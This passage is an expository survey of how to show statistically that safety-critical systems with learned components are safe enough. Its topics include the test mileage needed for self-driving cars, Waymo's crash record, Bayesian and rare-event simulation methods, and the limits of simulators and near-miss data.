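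Littlewood and Strigini had not proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which nobody can verify software, although some had cited their work for one. They said the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Others had used their work to argue that, because nobody can demonstrate $10^{-9}$, regulators are right to certify aircraft software without a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, replying that if a calculation leaves little ground for confidence, regulators and the public ought to know that.

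### How many miles?

The best-known application of this reasoning is to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the American research organization RAND, started from the 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2013. They asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to support three different claims about safety:

| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
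|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate is known to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, as $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$. Driving 11 billion miles gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5, 400 and 500 years to cover the three distances for deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before they sell the cars.

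On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly and asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. By his calculation, 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation. Putting 100,000 cars on public roads is already mass operation, so it can show whether the cars were safe enough only after other road users have borne the risk.

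Robotaxi companies have since taken that second route. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas without a human driver. In March it was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it covers the yearly distance of Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet in less than six weeks.

### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo publishes the percentage by which its crash rate falls below a human benchmark and the number of crashes this represents. Together these give the underlying counts, from which one can calculate approximate 95 percent intervals:

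| Outcome of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The intervals cover only chance in Waymo's own counts and treat the human rate as exact.

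These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and they have persisted as the mileage grew. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two peer-reviewed comparisons. In the first, which covered 7.1 million miles, the rate of injury crashes was 80 percent below that of human drivers. In the second, which covered 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85 percent reduction in suspected serious injuries in the second study.

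Waymo's staff did much of this work, so outside checks matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, did one such check and describes it in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers went through the crash reports from 2021 to 2024, covering about 50 million driverless miles, and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these than human drivers. It had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

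Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its category "serious injury or death" contains three crashes, so at most three were fatal. At the national rate from 2013, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. If there were no deaths, Waymo has just about reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required. With one death it would need about 435 million miles, and with three about 710 million. The national rate is also a poor benchmark here because it includes highways and rural roads.

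The record therefore strongly supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes and fewer serious ones than human drivers in the same areas. It makes a lower death rate plausible, since fatal crashes are usually severe in other ways too. But it does not establish one, because a system could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have a rare, deadly failure of its own.

### Routes, benchmarks and software versions

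The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways. The cities get little snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. These limits don't make the comparison unfair if the human figures come from similar streets, but the result may not hold on a mountain road in winter.

Human crash rates also vary a lot between places. In Waymo's benchmark, the rate of crashes with serious injury or death is about 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. An error in this adjustment could distort the result, but only a very large one would reverse it. Even if the low Phoenix rate applied everywhere, human drivers would have had about 27 serious crashes, compared with Waymo's three.

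Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes on average over the same 8.6 million miles, and about 15 percent of the time they would have had none. The result also depends on which crashes are counted. In San Francisco, IIHS found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The two figures count different crashes over different periods, which may explain the gap, but it is wide enough that any single number for "safer than a human" should come with a description of what it counts.

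People don't report all their crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without that correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people driving old cars. Comparing against sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter test, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance data are a partial substitute. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of claims over 25.3 million miles found 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims against Waymo than against drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than against drivers of the newest cars. The insurer Swiss Re led that study in collaboration with Waymo.

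Software updates are a more basic problem, because no single system drove all 271 million miles. Waymo pools all its software and hardware versions, since dividing the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. Its total passed 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, so it drove about 50 million in the following three months. Over that distance, human drivers would have had ten or eleven serious crashes, enough to reveal a large difference. At the national rate, they would have caused about half a death, which is far too few to reveal one. If Waymo replaces a version after three months, that version will not have driven far enough for anyone to measure its death rate.

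The pooled record is still relevant to the next version if the company develops and checks each version in much the same way. But this argument is about the company's process and needs its own evidence. Waymo accepts this, and uses separate checks before release to decide whether a new version is safe enough. It treats the crash record as a later test of whether those checks work.

### Adding what engineers already believe

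The rule of three uses only the test results. In practice, nobody would put a car on the road or a detector in a plant without some reason to expect it to work. An assessor can take such reasons into account with Bayesian statistics, starting with a "prior", which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updating it as results come in. But when a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail.

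*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a method called conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor has to state only one belief, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the failure probability is no higher than $\varepsilon$", where $\varepsilon$ is the engineers' goal. (The method also needs a lower limit on the failure probability, because no real system is perfect.) Infinitely many priors fit this belief, and the method picks the one that leads to the least favorable conclusion.

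For a test without failures, the worst prior has two points. With probability $\theta$ the system only just meets the goal $\varepsilon$, and with probability $1-\theta$ it is only just worse than the required limit $p$. A bad system that is barely too bad is the hardest to expose. After $n$ trials without failure, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is then at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

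Suppose the limit is still one missed leak in 1,000, but the engineers of the hypothetical detector are 90 percent confident before any leaks that it misses no more than one in 10,000. A detector that misses one leak in 10,000 has a 0.92 probability of catching 830 in a row, and one that misses one in 1,000 has a 0.44 probability. The odds in favor of the better detector are 9 to 1 before the test. If the detector catches all 830 leaks, the odds become $9 \times 0.92/0.44$, or about 19 to 1. The engineers therefore reach 95 percent confidence after 41 years instead of 150.

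With a prior confidence of 10 percent, the same calculation requires about 5,700 leaks, or 285 years. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. To show with 95 percent confidence that autonomous cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a tester needs 69 million miles without a death if he starts out 90 percent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer, and 476 million if he starts out 10 percent confident. The classical answer of 275 million lies in between.

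So the method saves a lot of testing only for people who were already fairly sure, and their confidence needs a justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be as good as their engineers believed. They expect the strongest support to come from simple safety mechanisms without machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by established methods. It is hard to see what would justify 90 percent confidence that an opaque model working alone meets a rate of one miss per 10,000.

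Under this method, a failure during the test greatly increases the amount of testing required. The worst prior then allows for the possibility that any system meeting the goal would be almost perfect, so even one failure is strong evidence that the system doesn't meet it. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, with a single death on record, their method requires 3.9 billion miles, while a standard Bayesian calculation with a flat prior requires 1.15 billion.

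The method can also handle a new software version or a move to another city. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99 percent confident that version B is no worse. Version B then needs 19 million miles of its own. At 80 percent confidence, it needs 170 million, more than version A needed. Version B can need more because the assessor had a direct belief about the quality of version A but only a comparison for version B. For the invented detector, a 1 percent doubt about whether retraining had made it worse would add about 240 leaks, or 12 years, to the testing.

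A short test is more useful when the plant's safety calculation needs an average failure probability rather than a 95 percent bound. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99 percent confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so before testing the expert has to assume an overall failure probability of about 0.0105. After only 50 demands without a failure, the figure drops to 0.00057, because a system that fails often would very likely have failed at least once. The invented company's plants have 50 leaks, and therefore 50 demands, in two and a half years. This result also depends on an initial confidence that someone has to defend, but it shows that ruling out a very unreliable system takes far fewer tests than confirming a very reliable one.

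### Representative inputs, an unchanged system and recognizable failures

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet in use, and most also assume a constant failure probability. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) argue in *CUBICS* that a constant probability rarely suits learned components, because their performance depends strongly on the situation. A camera system, for example, is more likely to fail in heavy rain.

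Suppose the hypothetical detector misses one leak in 10,000 in mild weather and one in 100 in hard frost. If 5 percent of leaks happen in frost, it misses about 0.6 leaks in 1,000 overall and meets the target. At a plant where half the leaks happen in frost, it misses about five in 1,000. Frost also undermines the assumption that trials are independent, because thirty leaks during one cold spell are closer to one trial repeated thirty times than to thirty separate trials.

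Herd and colleagues propose estimating the failure probability separately for each situation, then weighting the estimates by how often each situation occurs. When they applied this method to a model that detects people in driving images, they found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall figure had hidden. The method does not solve the shortage of evidence, however. Their simplest illustration combines rain, wind and time of day into eight situations. If the gas company wanted 3,000 leaks in each of eight situations, it would need 24,000 leaks, which would take 1,200 years to collect.

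The calculations also assume that the system stays the same during the test and afterwards. Conservative Bayesian inference relaxes this assumption, but with the drawback just described. A company that retrains its detector every year will never collect 3,000 leaks, or even 830, on one version. It could freeze the model, but known errors would then remain, and the sensors would still age.

Finally, someone has to notice each failure. A robotaxi's sensors record its collisions, so crashes are unusually good evidence. A gas leak that the detector misses may disperse before anyone smells it, and then the miss is never recorded. If the plants' staff discover only half of the missed leaks, 3,000 leaks without a known miss support a claim of one miss in 500 instead of one in 1,000. Supporting the claim of one in 1,000 would then take 300 years instead of 150.

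## Getting data on events that rarely happen

The invented gas company's 200 plants produce about 105 million sensor readings a year, but only 20 of these coincide with the start of a leak. After ten years the company has more than a billion readings but data on only 200 leaks. If its engineers then halve the rate of leaks, the next ten years will add only 100 more.

### The curse of rarity

The events that matter for safety are so rare, and depend on so many variables, that most available data contain very little information about them. Liu and Feng (2024) named this problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. As a system becomes safer, dangerous events become rarer, which makes further improvement harder. A crash may also require a series of misclassified images, which is much rarer than a single error.

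The shortage directly affects training, which repeatedly takes a batch of examples and uses them to calculate the gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters. With batches of 1,000 readings, only about one batch in 5,256 would contain a leak, so nearly every update to the gas-leak detector would be based on normal operation alone.

Liu and Feng prove a theorem about the noise this creates. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples that are safety-critical. Suppose that the contributions of ordinary examples cancel out on average but are individually as large as those of critical ones. Leaving out the ordinary examples then does not change the average direction, and the variance of the estimated gradient satisfies

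$$\text{Var}(\text{all examples}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\text{Var}(\text{critical examples only})$$

If one example in a million is critical, the ordinary examples make the variance at least a million times larger, so the program needs about a million times as much data to estimate the useful signal equally well.

The factor of a million is an idealization. Ordinary contributions are about as large as critical ones mainly at the start of training, when the parameters are random. But a leak detector still has a lot to learn from normal readings then, so their contributions don't cancel out. Later they may nearly cancel out, but by then they are probably also small. The theorem best fits the task Liu and Feng had in mind, training simulated drivers to provoke crashes.

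### Reweighting and copying

The cheapest remedy uses data a company already has. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) lists the standard techniques. Developers can show the model each rare example many times (oversampling), discard some of the common ones (undersampling), or penalize errors on rare examples more heavily.

All three assume that the available rare examples represent those still to come. Repeating 200 leaks five million times each would balance the gas company's dataset, but the dataset would still contain only 200 different leaks, and the model might memorize their accidental features. According to Liu and Feng, existing rebalancing methods usually handle datasets with fewer than 1,000 common examples for each rare one, while in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one.

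Balancing also distorts a model's probabilities. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of leaks and normal readings assigns a certain reading a 99.8 percent chance of being a leak. In a real plant, where leaks are far rarer, the same reading has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a leak. The company has to correct the output for the real leak rate before comparing it with a shutdown threshold.

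Companies could also pool their data on rare events. The National Academies found few public datasets for safety-critical uses, and those cover very few kinds of system. They recommend creating more datasets, each divided into scenarios, with an estimate of the harm that could result in each scenario.

### Near misses as stand-ins for accidents

Near misses are more common than accidents, and companies often use them as a substitute for accident data. They are also useful in training. An earlier version of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) points out that the model needs examples in which a car avoided the crash, as well as crash data.

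Using near misses to estimate the rate of severe accidents requires stronger assumptions. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked on industrial safety in the 1930s. ISHN's *The safety triangle* explains that he proposed a fixed ratio of 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. He also claimed that minor and major injuries have the same causes. If both claims were true, a plant could estimate its rate of major injuries by counting near misses and dividing by 300.

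Driving data suggest that the ratio of near crashes to crashes is not fixed. In one American study, researchers equipped 100 cars with recording devices for a year. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* uses 68 crashes and 760 near crashes from that study, or about 11 near crashes per crash. *Crashing Left vs. Right* reports 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near crashes from a larger study, SHRP 2, or about 1.6 near crashes per crash. Applying the first ratio to the second study's near crashes would have predicted only about 200 crashes.

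Definitions probably explain much of the difference. SHRP 2 counted a crash whenever a vehicle touched an object or a tire left the road. Near crashes are even harder to define. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* notes that researchers find different numbers of near crashes in the same driving data because they set different thresholds for braking, acceleration or distance. A ratio from one study therefore can't be used in another unless both define crashes and near crashes the same way.

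Near misses carry some information about severe accidents at the same site. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) tested this on records from more than 25,000 establishments. According to ISHN's interview with Yorio, less severe events in a mine can help predict a later fatal event there. This could be because both reflect how well the mine is run.

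Fatal and non-fatal accidents may have different causes. *Fatal and non-fatal occupational accidents* compares 20 fatal accidents with 79 serious non-fatal ones. The two groups differed in the type of accident and in the contributing factors. The sample is small, but it gives reason not to assume that a company that prevents minor accidents will prevent deaths in proportion.

The evidence therefore supports using near misses to find sites that need attention, but not to calculate the rate of disasters. Near-miss data can also omit errors by a learned component, because researchers usually recognize a near crash by a sudden evasive maneuver, and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't make one. Unless the pedestrian jumps aside, the car's most dangerous kind of error may appear in the record only when it kills someone.

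### Staged tests

Engineers can also cause the rare event on purpose. If the gas company released small amounts of gas at a test site ten times a day, it would reach 3,000 leaks in 300 days instead of 150 years. Staged leaks can replace real ones only if they resemble them in every respect that affects the detector. But the company would choose harmless quantities and convenient places, and it could not stage a ruptured pipe next to a furnace.

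Testers can also easily stage the wrong situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90 percent of autonomous cars' crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behavior beforehand. This doesn't mean ordinary conditions are more dangerous per mile, since most driving happens in them. The paper proposes a test modeled on the human driving test, covering both emergencies and routine skills, such as following another car, at several levels of risk.

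### Simulating a one-in-a-million event

In a simulation, engineers can create dangerous events without hurting anyone. But if the simulated world is realistic, disasters are as rare there as outside. Suppose an event has probability $p$ and engineers estimate it by running the simulation $N$ times and counting. They expect to see the event $Np$ times, and the relative error of the estimate is about

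$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

Estimating an event's probability $p$ with a relative error of 10 percent requires 100 occurrences of the event, and therefore $100/p$ simulation runs. For a one-in-a-million event, that is 100 million runs. At one second per run, a single computer would need more than three years.

Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating the dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Let $f(x)$ be the natural probability of a situation $x$, and $g(x)$ its probability in the altered simulation. Each run in which the event happens counts as $f(x)/g(x)$ events instead of one:

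$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{event in run } i\}\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives this formula and notes that the average of such estimates is the true probability. It is hard to choose $g$ so that individual estimates don't vary too much.

Suppose the hypothetical detector misses a leak whenever its air inlet is iced over during a gale. Ice and gales each accompany one leak in 1,000, and the simulator treats them as independent, so this kind of miss has a probability of $10^{-6}$. The engineers change the simulator so that ice and gales each occur in half of the runs. Both then occur in a quarter of the runs, and each of those runs gets a weight of $10^{-6}/0.25 = 4 \times 10^{-6}$. In 300 runs the engineers see about 75 misses, so they estimate the probability as $75 \times 4 \times 10^{-6}/300 = 10^{-6}$.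 The relative error is 10 percent, the same as with 100 million runs of the original simulator.

The saving is this large only because the engineers already knew which conditions were dangerous. Suppose the detector also misses leaks when dust clogs a filter, which happens in one leak in 100,000, and nobody has thought of this. The true probability of a miss is then about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. The 300 runs would almost certainly include no dust, so the engineers would report a figure that looks precise but is eleven times too low. If one run did include dust in otherwise ordinary weather, it would have a weight of about 4, and the estimate would jump to 0.013, more than 1,000 times too high.

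Long simulations make the weights harder to control, because the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at each step. If the altered simulation differs from the natural one by 10 percent at each of 100 steps, always in the same direction, the combined factor is about 14,000. Liu and Feng say this is why many methods handled only short stretches of road with few other vehicles.

### Reaching the event in stages

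Subset simulation divides the path to a rare event into steps that are each fairly likely. Engineers have used it for over two decades to assess structures, and it works without their knowing the dangerous conditions in advance. They need a score that measures how close a run came to failure. For the gas-leak detector, this could be the delay before the alarm, with a miss defined as a delay of more than 30 minutes.

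They first simulate 1,000 leaks and keep the 100 with the longest delays. If the shortest of those delays is two minutes, then a delay of at least two minutes has a probability of about 0.1. Next they make small random changes to the 100 leaks, such as slightly more wind, and reject any change that brings the delay below two minutes. In this way they generate 1,000 new leaks that all have delays of at least two minutes. They again keep the slowest 100, which sets a higher threshold, and continue until the threshold reaches 30 minutes. If this takes six stages, the estimate is

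$$\hat{p} = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10^{-6}$$

Each stage estimates a probability of 0.1 from 1,000 runs, with a relative error of $\sqrt{0.9/(0.1 \times 1{,}000)}$, or about 9.5 percent. The squared errors add up over six independent stages, so the total relative error is about $\sqrt{6} \times 9.5$ percent, or 23 percent. The engineers therefore need about 6,000 runs, while plain simulation would need 18.5 million for the same precision. For a 10 percent error, they would need about 32,400 runs instead of 100 million. In practice the error is larger than calculated here, because leaks made by changing the same earlier leak resemble each other.

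The score has to change as conditions approach those that cause the failure. If the detector responds promptly in every other condition but fails completely when ice and a gale coincide, the long delays found in the early stages won't lead the search towards that combination. Learned components may well fail this abruptly.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the handmade score with a learned one. An encoder turns each input into a point in an abstract space, and the score measures how near the point lies to known failures. When the method was used to estimate how often a model misreads handwritten digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of conventional subset simulation. Building the score requires labeled examples of failures, so the method helps most when engineers have already found some failures and want to know how often failures occur.

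### From accelerated driving tests to current methods

The best-known use of importance sampling for learned drivers is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), in which Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to test a car. These drivers mostly behave as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous maneuver, such as cutting in. The researchers then weight each crash by how likely the same sequence of maneuvers would be in natural traffic.

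Ordinary training failed because dangerous events were so rare in the data, a problem known as the curse of rarity. In a related experiment, where the task was to cause crashes, the researchers removed every time step without danger, which was 99.3 percent of the total. A network trained on the remaining data learned the task, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

In a simulation of a two-lane highway, a 400-meter test drive in natural traffic ended in a crash about once in six million attempts, compared with about once in 300 with the trained drivers. Using the trained drivers, Feng and colleagues needed an average of 91,000 test drives to estimate the natural crash rate to within 30 percent, instead of 190 million. They also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the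 other, while natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

These results show that the method reproduces the crash rate of the natural simulation much faster. That rate may still differ from the one on real roads. For example, the tests varied the other vehicles and the road layout, but not the weather.

Researchers have since applied such methods to harder systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy et al., 2026) tests the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and random errors distort the truck's estimate of its position. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 plain runs, which took 26 hours. At that speed, 100 million runs would take 150 years.

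They then tried two search methods, training each on 1,000 runs and evaluating it on 300. The first learned to add errors that cause a collision and did so in 95 percent of runs, but nearly always in the same way. The second found nine collisions, which were more varied and more probable. In five of the nine, the truck could still have braked in time, so the planner was at fault. Finding such collisions is very useful for repairing the software, but it does not measure how often they would happen on the road.

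*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) stresses the difference between finding a failure and measuring how often it happens. Its method first uses logical proof to establish whether a program fails in whole regions of inputs. In one example, a proof shows that a program is safe for all inputs below 50, which make up 99.43 percent of use. The method then samples only the remaining inputs, where each run is 176 times more informative. It needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling. Because the method relies on the branches in a program's code, it seems better suited to conventional software around a learned component than to a large neural network.

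*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how often a language model produces a rare output. The method alters a copy of the model to produce that output more often, then corrects for the change. Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested it on outputs whose probabilities they could determine independently. For probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation needed to train the copy. With only 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of the estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. An error of that size can move a system by more than one safety integrity level, but the estimate is still much better than seeing no events at all. The models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

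### Combining physics with data

All these methods need a simulator, and someone has to supply the knowledge in it. In their golf example, Agrell and colleagues take that knowledge from data and physics. The 8,500 simulated shots show how much players vary in aim, spin and launch angle with each club, and the equation of flight describes how gravity and air affect the ball. To predict a tournament on the moon, the researchers can keep the recorded variation between swings, change the gravity and air density in the equation, and calculate thousands of lunar shots. A model trained on these shots can then recommend a club.

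Training a model is useful even when the equation already gives the answer, because simulations of industrial equipment can take days and an operator may have only seconds. Engineers can run the slow simulation in advance for many situations and train a fast model to imitate it. DNV recommends concentrating these runs near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and penalizing errors in training according to their consequences.

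Engineers can use physics to calculate when a car will tip over in a sharp turn, without any accident data and before anyone builds the car. Let $h$ be the height of the car's center of mass, $b$ half the distance between its left and right wheels, $r$ the radius of the turn, $g$ the acceleration of gravity and $\mu$ the friction coefficient of the tires. In the simplest model, the car tips at a speed of $\sqrt{grb/h}$ and skids at $\sqrt{\mu g r}$, so it tips before it skids if $b/h$ is smaller than $\mu$. But Mercedes-Benz launched its A-class in 1997 without noticing that it could roll over in an evasive maneuver at a fairly low speed, and a Swedish magazine discovered the problem. Agrell and colleagues conclude that engineers have to search the possible conditions systematically, because knowing the physics doesn't guarantee that they will check the right case.

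The approach would suit part of the gas company's problem. Engineers understand how gas spreads in wind, so they could simulate leaks of many sizes in weather the plants have never recorded. They know less about how years of exposure to dust and chemicals affect a sensor, so they would need to measure that.

DNV limits its argument to problems for which causal knowledge is available, at least in principle. That does not cover most human behavior. Developers can calculate a car's stopping distance from physics, but no equation predicts when a pedestrian will step into the road or how a tired operator will respond to an alarm. They have to predict such behavior from data, and dangerous behavior is rare in that data too. Liu and Feng note that even a small error in predicting a pedestrian's path can cause a false alarm or a collision.

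### Do pretrained models and learned simulators end the shortage?

One reply is that data about the task itself matter less than they used to. People learn to drive in under 100 hours, without first seeing a crash, because they already know a great deal about the world. Large pretrained models also acquire general knowledge from huge collections of text and images. A model trained on thousands of pictures of mattresses may recognize one on a highway even if its driving data contain none. Liu and Feng themselves consider such models a promising way around the curse of rarity, although they worry that the models tend to produce false information.

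Progress in driving gives this reply some support. In 2024 Liu and Feng wrote that no car able to drive itself without human supervision was commercially available. Liu and colleagues report that by early 2026 Waymo had opened its service to the public in ten American cities, and its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Evidently the rarity of dangerous events did not prevent Waymo from building a good driving system. The crash record can't show how much of this success came from pretrained models and how much from simulation, better sensors or many millions of miles on the road.

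Learned simulators would go further by generating the missing events. They are trained on recorded traffic and can produce new situations without anyone writing rules for each driver. The National Academies expect generative models to help create training data. But a generator trained on almost no crashes has to extrapolate what people do just before one. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how existing crash simulations represent driver behavior, vehicle motion and the frequency of different situations. To address them, it retrieves similar real crashes and uses them to guide the generated ones. So even learned simulators benefit from records of real accidents, which remain scarce.

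Invented events can still improve a model when their frequencies are wrong. If a simulator produces too many pedestrians who run into the road, the car gets extra practice and may at worst become too cautious. But an estimate of the car's crash rate will be wrong too, because it depends on how often people run into the road. Pretrained models and learned simulators have therefore helped more with the shortage of training data than with the shortage of evidence about safety. The National Academies add that it is hard to anticipate what new things will appear in an open environment. Developers can't request a situation from a generator if nobody has thought of it.

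### How a simulator's errors limit the evidence

More runs reduce the random error in a simulated probability, but not the error in the simulator. In the iced inlet example, 300 runs gave a probability of $10^{-6}$ with a relative error of 10 percent, but the simulator treated ice and gales as independent. If winter storms often bring both, so that a tenth of the leaks with ice also happen in a gale, the true probability is $10^{-4}$. The estimate would then be too low by a factor of 100, however many runs the engineers did.

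*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that accelerated methods typically need fully specified assumptions, detailed data or a validated simulation. Warner and colleagues avoid part of this requirement by choosing a distribution meant as an upper limit on sensor errors, instead of measuring the truck's actual errors. Their conclusions then apply to any sensor that meets the limit. But their distribution limits the size of the errors and treats the error at each moment as independent. A slightly misaligned sensor makes the same error at every moment, and their model would make such a long series of errors in one direction extremely improbable.

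Situations that the simulator leaves out are even harder to handle. If insects block the air inlet in one leak in 1,000 and the detector misses all of those leaks, its true miss rate is at least $10^{-3}$, regardless of the simulated rate. To show from experience alone that such omitted failures affect fewer than one leak in a million, the company would need about three million real leaks with no such failure, or 150,000 years of operation.

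Simulated failures are easier to confirm than simulated safety. If a simulation produces a collision, engineers can often recreate the situation on a test track and check whether the collision would really happen. A simulation without collisions tells them only about the conditions that someone built into it.

Real data can still test part of a simulated probability. In the six-stage example, the gas company could compare the simulated delays with those in its 200 real leaks. If the simulator is accurate, about 20 of the real delays should exceed the first threshold and about two the second. If 60 exceed the first, the simulator is clearly too optimistic. Beyond the second threshold the company has almost no data to compare, so the remaining four stages, which together lower the probability by a factor of 10,000, depend on the simulator or on extrapolating from the longest delays on record.

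## Checking what an opaque model has learned

The hypothetical gas company can't wait for 3,000 leaks, and its simulator leaves out anything nobody thought of. Its engineers could better predict the detector's behavior in untested conditions if they knew how it recognizes a leak.

Suppose staff at the invented plants switched the gas sensors to a high-sensitivity mode whenever they confirmed a leak, and all the readings labeled "leak" were taken after the switch. A detector trained on these records could learn to detect the sensor mode instead of the gas. It would catch every leak in a test set drawn from the same records. In use, it would miss every leak that staff had not yet confirmed, because the sensors would still be in normal mode.

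### Predictions, error rates and mechanisms

The simplest falsifiable claim about a model is a single prediction. If the hypothetical detector classifies a reading as normal but a technician finds gas escaping, the prediction was false.

A claimed error rate describes many predictions, so one miss doesn't refute it. But if a supplier claims that its leak detector misses only one leak in 1,000, and it misses three of its first 300, the claim would be hard to defend. At the claimed rate, the chance of three or more misses in 300 leaks is about 0.4 percent.

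A claim about mechanism has further consequences that an engineer can test without waiting for an accident. If the detector raises the alarm because of the gas concentration, it should do so whatever mode the sensors are in, and at plants that were not in its training data.

People can count an opaque model's prediction errors as easily as any other model's. But they can't read its mechanism from its millions of parameters, so they don't know which consequences of that mechanism to test. This is the main sense in which such models are "less falsifiable", as Agrell and colleagues put it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a partial remedy. The engineer writes down how the model ought to behave, in what the paper calls a contract, and then looks for inputs on which it behaves differently.

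### When a good fit is weak evidence

A model's fit to its training data is evidence of a real pattern only if the model would probably have fitted badly without one. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{fit})}{P(\text{no pattern}\mid\text{fit})} = \frac{P(\text{fit}\mid\text{pattern})}{P(\text{fit}\mid\text{no pattern})}\times\frac{P(\text{pattern})}{P(\text{no pattern})}$$

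A simple leak detector might report a leak whenever the gas concentration exceeds a threshold. With 20 readings at different concentrations, moving the threshold gives 21 ways to divide the readings, but there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to label them. If the labels came from coin tosses, the chance that some threshold fits them all would be about 1 in 50,000. A perfect fit can therefore multiply the odds of a real pattern by 50,000. If the model is flexible enough to fit all million labelings, a perfect fit leaves the odds unchanged.

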